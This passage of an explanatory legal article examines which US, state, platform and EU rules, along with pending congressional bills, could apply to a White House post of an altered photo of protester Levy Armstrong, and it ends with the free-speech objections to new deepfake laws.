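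A retaliation claim would be difficult because the alleged punishment was itself speech. Courts have generally allowed officials to criticise and even insult their critics, as long as they do not threaten or coerce them. Levy Armstrong could argue that inventing evidence about a prisoner's behaviour is worse than an insult, especially when the same government is trying to imprison her. No court appears to have decided whether a faked photograph can count as unlawful retaliation.

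Even if Levy Armstrong proved retaliation, she probably could not get damages. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court first allowed a person to sue federal officers for damages directly under the Constitution. According to a summary of the law from the LSU Law Center, people may bring such suits over intentional wrongs excluded from the Tort Claims Act if those wrongs violate the Constitution. But the Court has since severely limited these suits, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it refused to allow them for retaliation against speech.

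Levy Armstrong could still ask a judge to order the White House to remove the post or label it. That would avoid the rules on damages and address a harm that continues as long as the picture stays online. But she would have to persuade the judge that publishing the picture was unconstitutional.

### Rules on official communication

Goldman and EFF both called the image propaganda. Federal law does restrict propaganda, but the legal meaning is much narrower than the everyday one. Congress's annual spending laws forbid the use of public money for "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, applies the ban to three kinds of material:

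- **Covert propaganda**, which hides from its audience that the government produced it.
- **Self-aggrandisement**, which inflates the importance of an agency or its officials.
- **Purely partisan material**, which has no connection with an agency's official work.

The White House hid the editing of the image but not its source, since it posted the image on its official account under its own name. By contrast, the GAO ruled in 2015 that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban by concealing its authorship of a message about a water rule, even though the message was not a fabrication. The agency had arranged for supporters to post the message on their own accounts, where people could not tell that the government had written it.

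A complaint that the image was purely partisan would have a better chance, because the caption used the label "far-left". But the post also announced a federal arrest, which officials could call government business. The GAO has also been lenient about misleading content. In 2004 it found that government advertisements about Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, had notable omissions but did not break the ban.

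The ban is worded broadly enough to cover White House spending. But enforcement is weak, because the GAO can issue an opinion but cannot punish anyone, and private citizens cannot sue under the ban. The GAO does not appear to have published an opinion on the image.

The Information Quality Act of 2000 seems closer to the problem because it is about accuracy. Under it, the White House budget office issued guidelines requiring agencies to ensure that the information they publish is accurate and unbiased, and to let affected people request corrections. But the guidelines exclude press releases, and officials could argue that a social media post announcing an arrest is much the same.

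The guidelines also probably do not cover the president's communications staff. The relevant definition of "agency" includes the Executive Office of the President, but the Supreme Court has read similar wording in the Freedom of Information Act to exclude the president's immediate staff. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the Information Quality Act gives people no enforceable right to accurate information.

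The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people stronger rights, including the right to sue when an agency intentionally mishandles records about them. It might apply to the original photo if Homeland Security retrieved it from a filing system it searches by name. Courts have mostly held that the Act does not cover the White House Office, which published the altered version.

No federal law or policy appears to have required the White House to label the image. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the budget office to write guidance for agencies on labelling the synthetic content they publish. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, a year before the White House posted the image.

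Goldman said the American system had assumed that voters would punish politicians who publish falsehoods, but that this model had "clearly broken down".

### Deepfake laws and X's own rules

Most existing deepfake laws cover sexual content or elections. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The picture of Levy Armstrong shows her fully clothed, so the Act does not apply.

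Minnesota has one law against sexual deepfakes and another against deepfakes intended to influence elections. The altered image probably fits the election law's definition of a deepfake, which covers pictures realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe someone did something they did not do. But prosecutors would have to prove that someone published it during a set period before an election or party convention, intending to hurt a candidate or affect the result. Levy Armstrong was not running for office. X sued in 2025 to overturn the election law on free-speech grounds.

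A state would also struggle to use either law against the White House, because the Constitution limits states' power to prosecute federal officials for carrying out their duties.

X has a rule against altered media that is likely to deceive people and cause harm. It exempts memes and satire only if they do not cause significant confusion about whether the media is authentic, so the White House's explanation that the image was a meme would not automatically exempt it. The image was realistic, materially altered and unlabelled, so it meets most of the rule's criteria, though X could dispute whether it caused the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent.

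X does not appear to have removed, restricted or labelled the post. Users wrote the Community Note beneath it, so the note is not evidence that X enforced its rule. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so Levy Armstrong could not realistically sue X. The section also protects users who share other people's content, which would probably help Vice President Vance if she sued him for reposting the image.

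### The European disclosure duty

The European Union has a rule much closer to what the critics wanted. Article 50 of its AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial or manipulated, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, more than six months after the White House's post.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The picture of Levy Armstrong fits that definition if AI made the change. Public authorities count as users of AI, so a European government's press office would have to label a similar picture.

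There are two main exceptions. Disclosure is not required when the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. That might cover an undercover operation, but officials would find it hard to argue that mocking a suspect helps to prosecute her. The creator of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose the manipulation, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Calling the image a meme would therefore, at most, change how prominent the label had to be.

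The rule would not cover a picture altered by hand, and each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies. It would also be of little use against the White House, since a European regulator could hardly fine the US government.

### Bills in Congress

The American proposal that best fits the episode is the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act. Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 10 December 2025, six weeks before the episode. The bill would forbid federal officials, including the president and White House staff, to publish AI-made or AI-altered content without a prominent disclaimer. In a press release from his office, Foster said officials in "our nation's highest office" should not use AI in ways that could mislead the public, whether on purpose or by accident.

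Under this bill, the White House would have had to say in plain language that AI had altered the photograph and briefly describe how. Adding a caption or adjusting the brightness would not require a disclaimer unless it materially changed the picture's meaning. The bill exempts posts on personal accounts only if they are unrelated to official duties, so many of Trump's Truth Social posts would need disclaimers.

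Under the bill, if the president or the head of the GAO found a violation, the White House would have to retract the content as far as possible and send a correction to the same audience. The officials responsible could face discipline. But the bill would not give the person in the picture a right to sue, and it would apply only to generative AI. The White House has never disclosed how it altered the photo, so an investigator might first have to prove that AI was involved.

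The bill had not moved beyond its introduction by May, according to a list of AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026).

Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people control over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Piracy Monitor reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 23 June 2026. The bill covers genuine images in which someone has "materially altered" the fundamental character of a person's appearance, which could include the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, Mitch Glazier, who heads the recording industry's trade association, said the White House's AI framework recommends the measure. The new right would do little for Levy Armstrong unless it overcame the government's immunity and applied to pictures published before it became law.

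Three other proposals would have done less for her:

- **The DEFIANCE Act** would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. It passed the Senate without objection on 13 January 2026, Hoodline (2026) reported, nine days before the White House's post. An August list from Steptoe (2026) showed no further progress.
- **The AI Labeling Act**, announced in June 2026, would require visible and machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). An image from a compliant tool would have arrived at the White House with a label on it.
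- **The AI Impersonation Prevention Act** would forbid people to impersonate federal officials with AI in order to mislead, according to the Office of Rep. Yassamin Ansari (2025). It would protect officials from deceptive fakes, but not members of the public from fakes that officials publish.

None of these bills appears to have been a response to the altered image. There is also no sign of a congressional letter or formal ethics complaint about it, though someone may have sent one privately.

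### The free-speech case against new restrictions

Opponents of deepfake laws argue that false speech is often legally protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and several justices said it was better to expose a lie. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it. The judge accepted that such fakes could do harm but found that the law restricted too much humour and criticism.

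Strict liability for platforms could also suppress lawful pictures. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that the bill could cost platforms up to $750,000 per work and would require them to monitor for AI likenesses as well as respond to complaints. A company would then have good reason to delete a doubtful image, even a legitimate joke about a politician.

The Justice Department could also enforce a broad federal ban selectively, using it against Gavin Newsom's parodies of Trump but not against the White House's pictures. Anyone who thinks the government prosecuted Levy Armstrong for her politics should be wary of giving it another speech crime to charge people with.

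These objections are much weaker against the REAL Act, because the First Amendment protects people from the government and does not give officials a right to publish unlabelled fakes in the government's name. Congress already sets conditions on agencies' publicity spending. A president could still argue that Congress has no power to dictate how he communicates with the public, and the courts have not settled how far such a rule could go.
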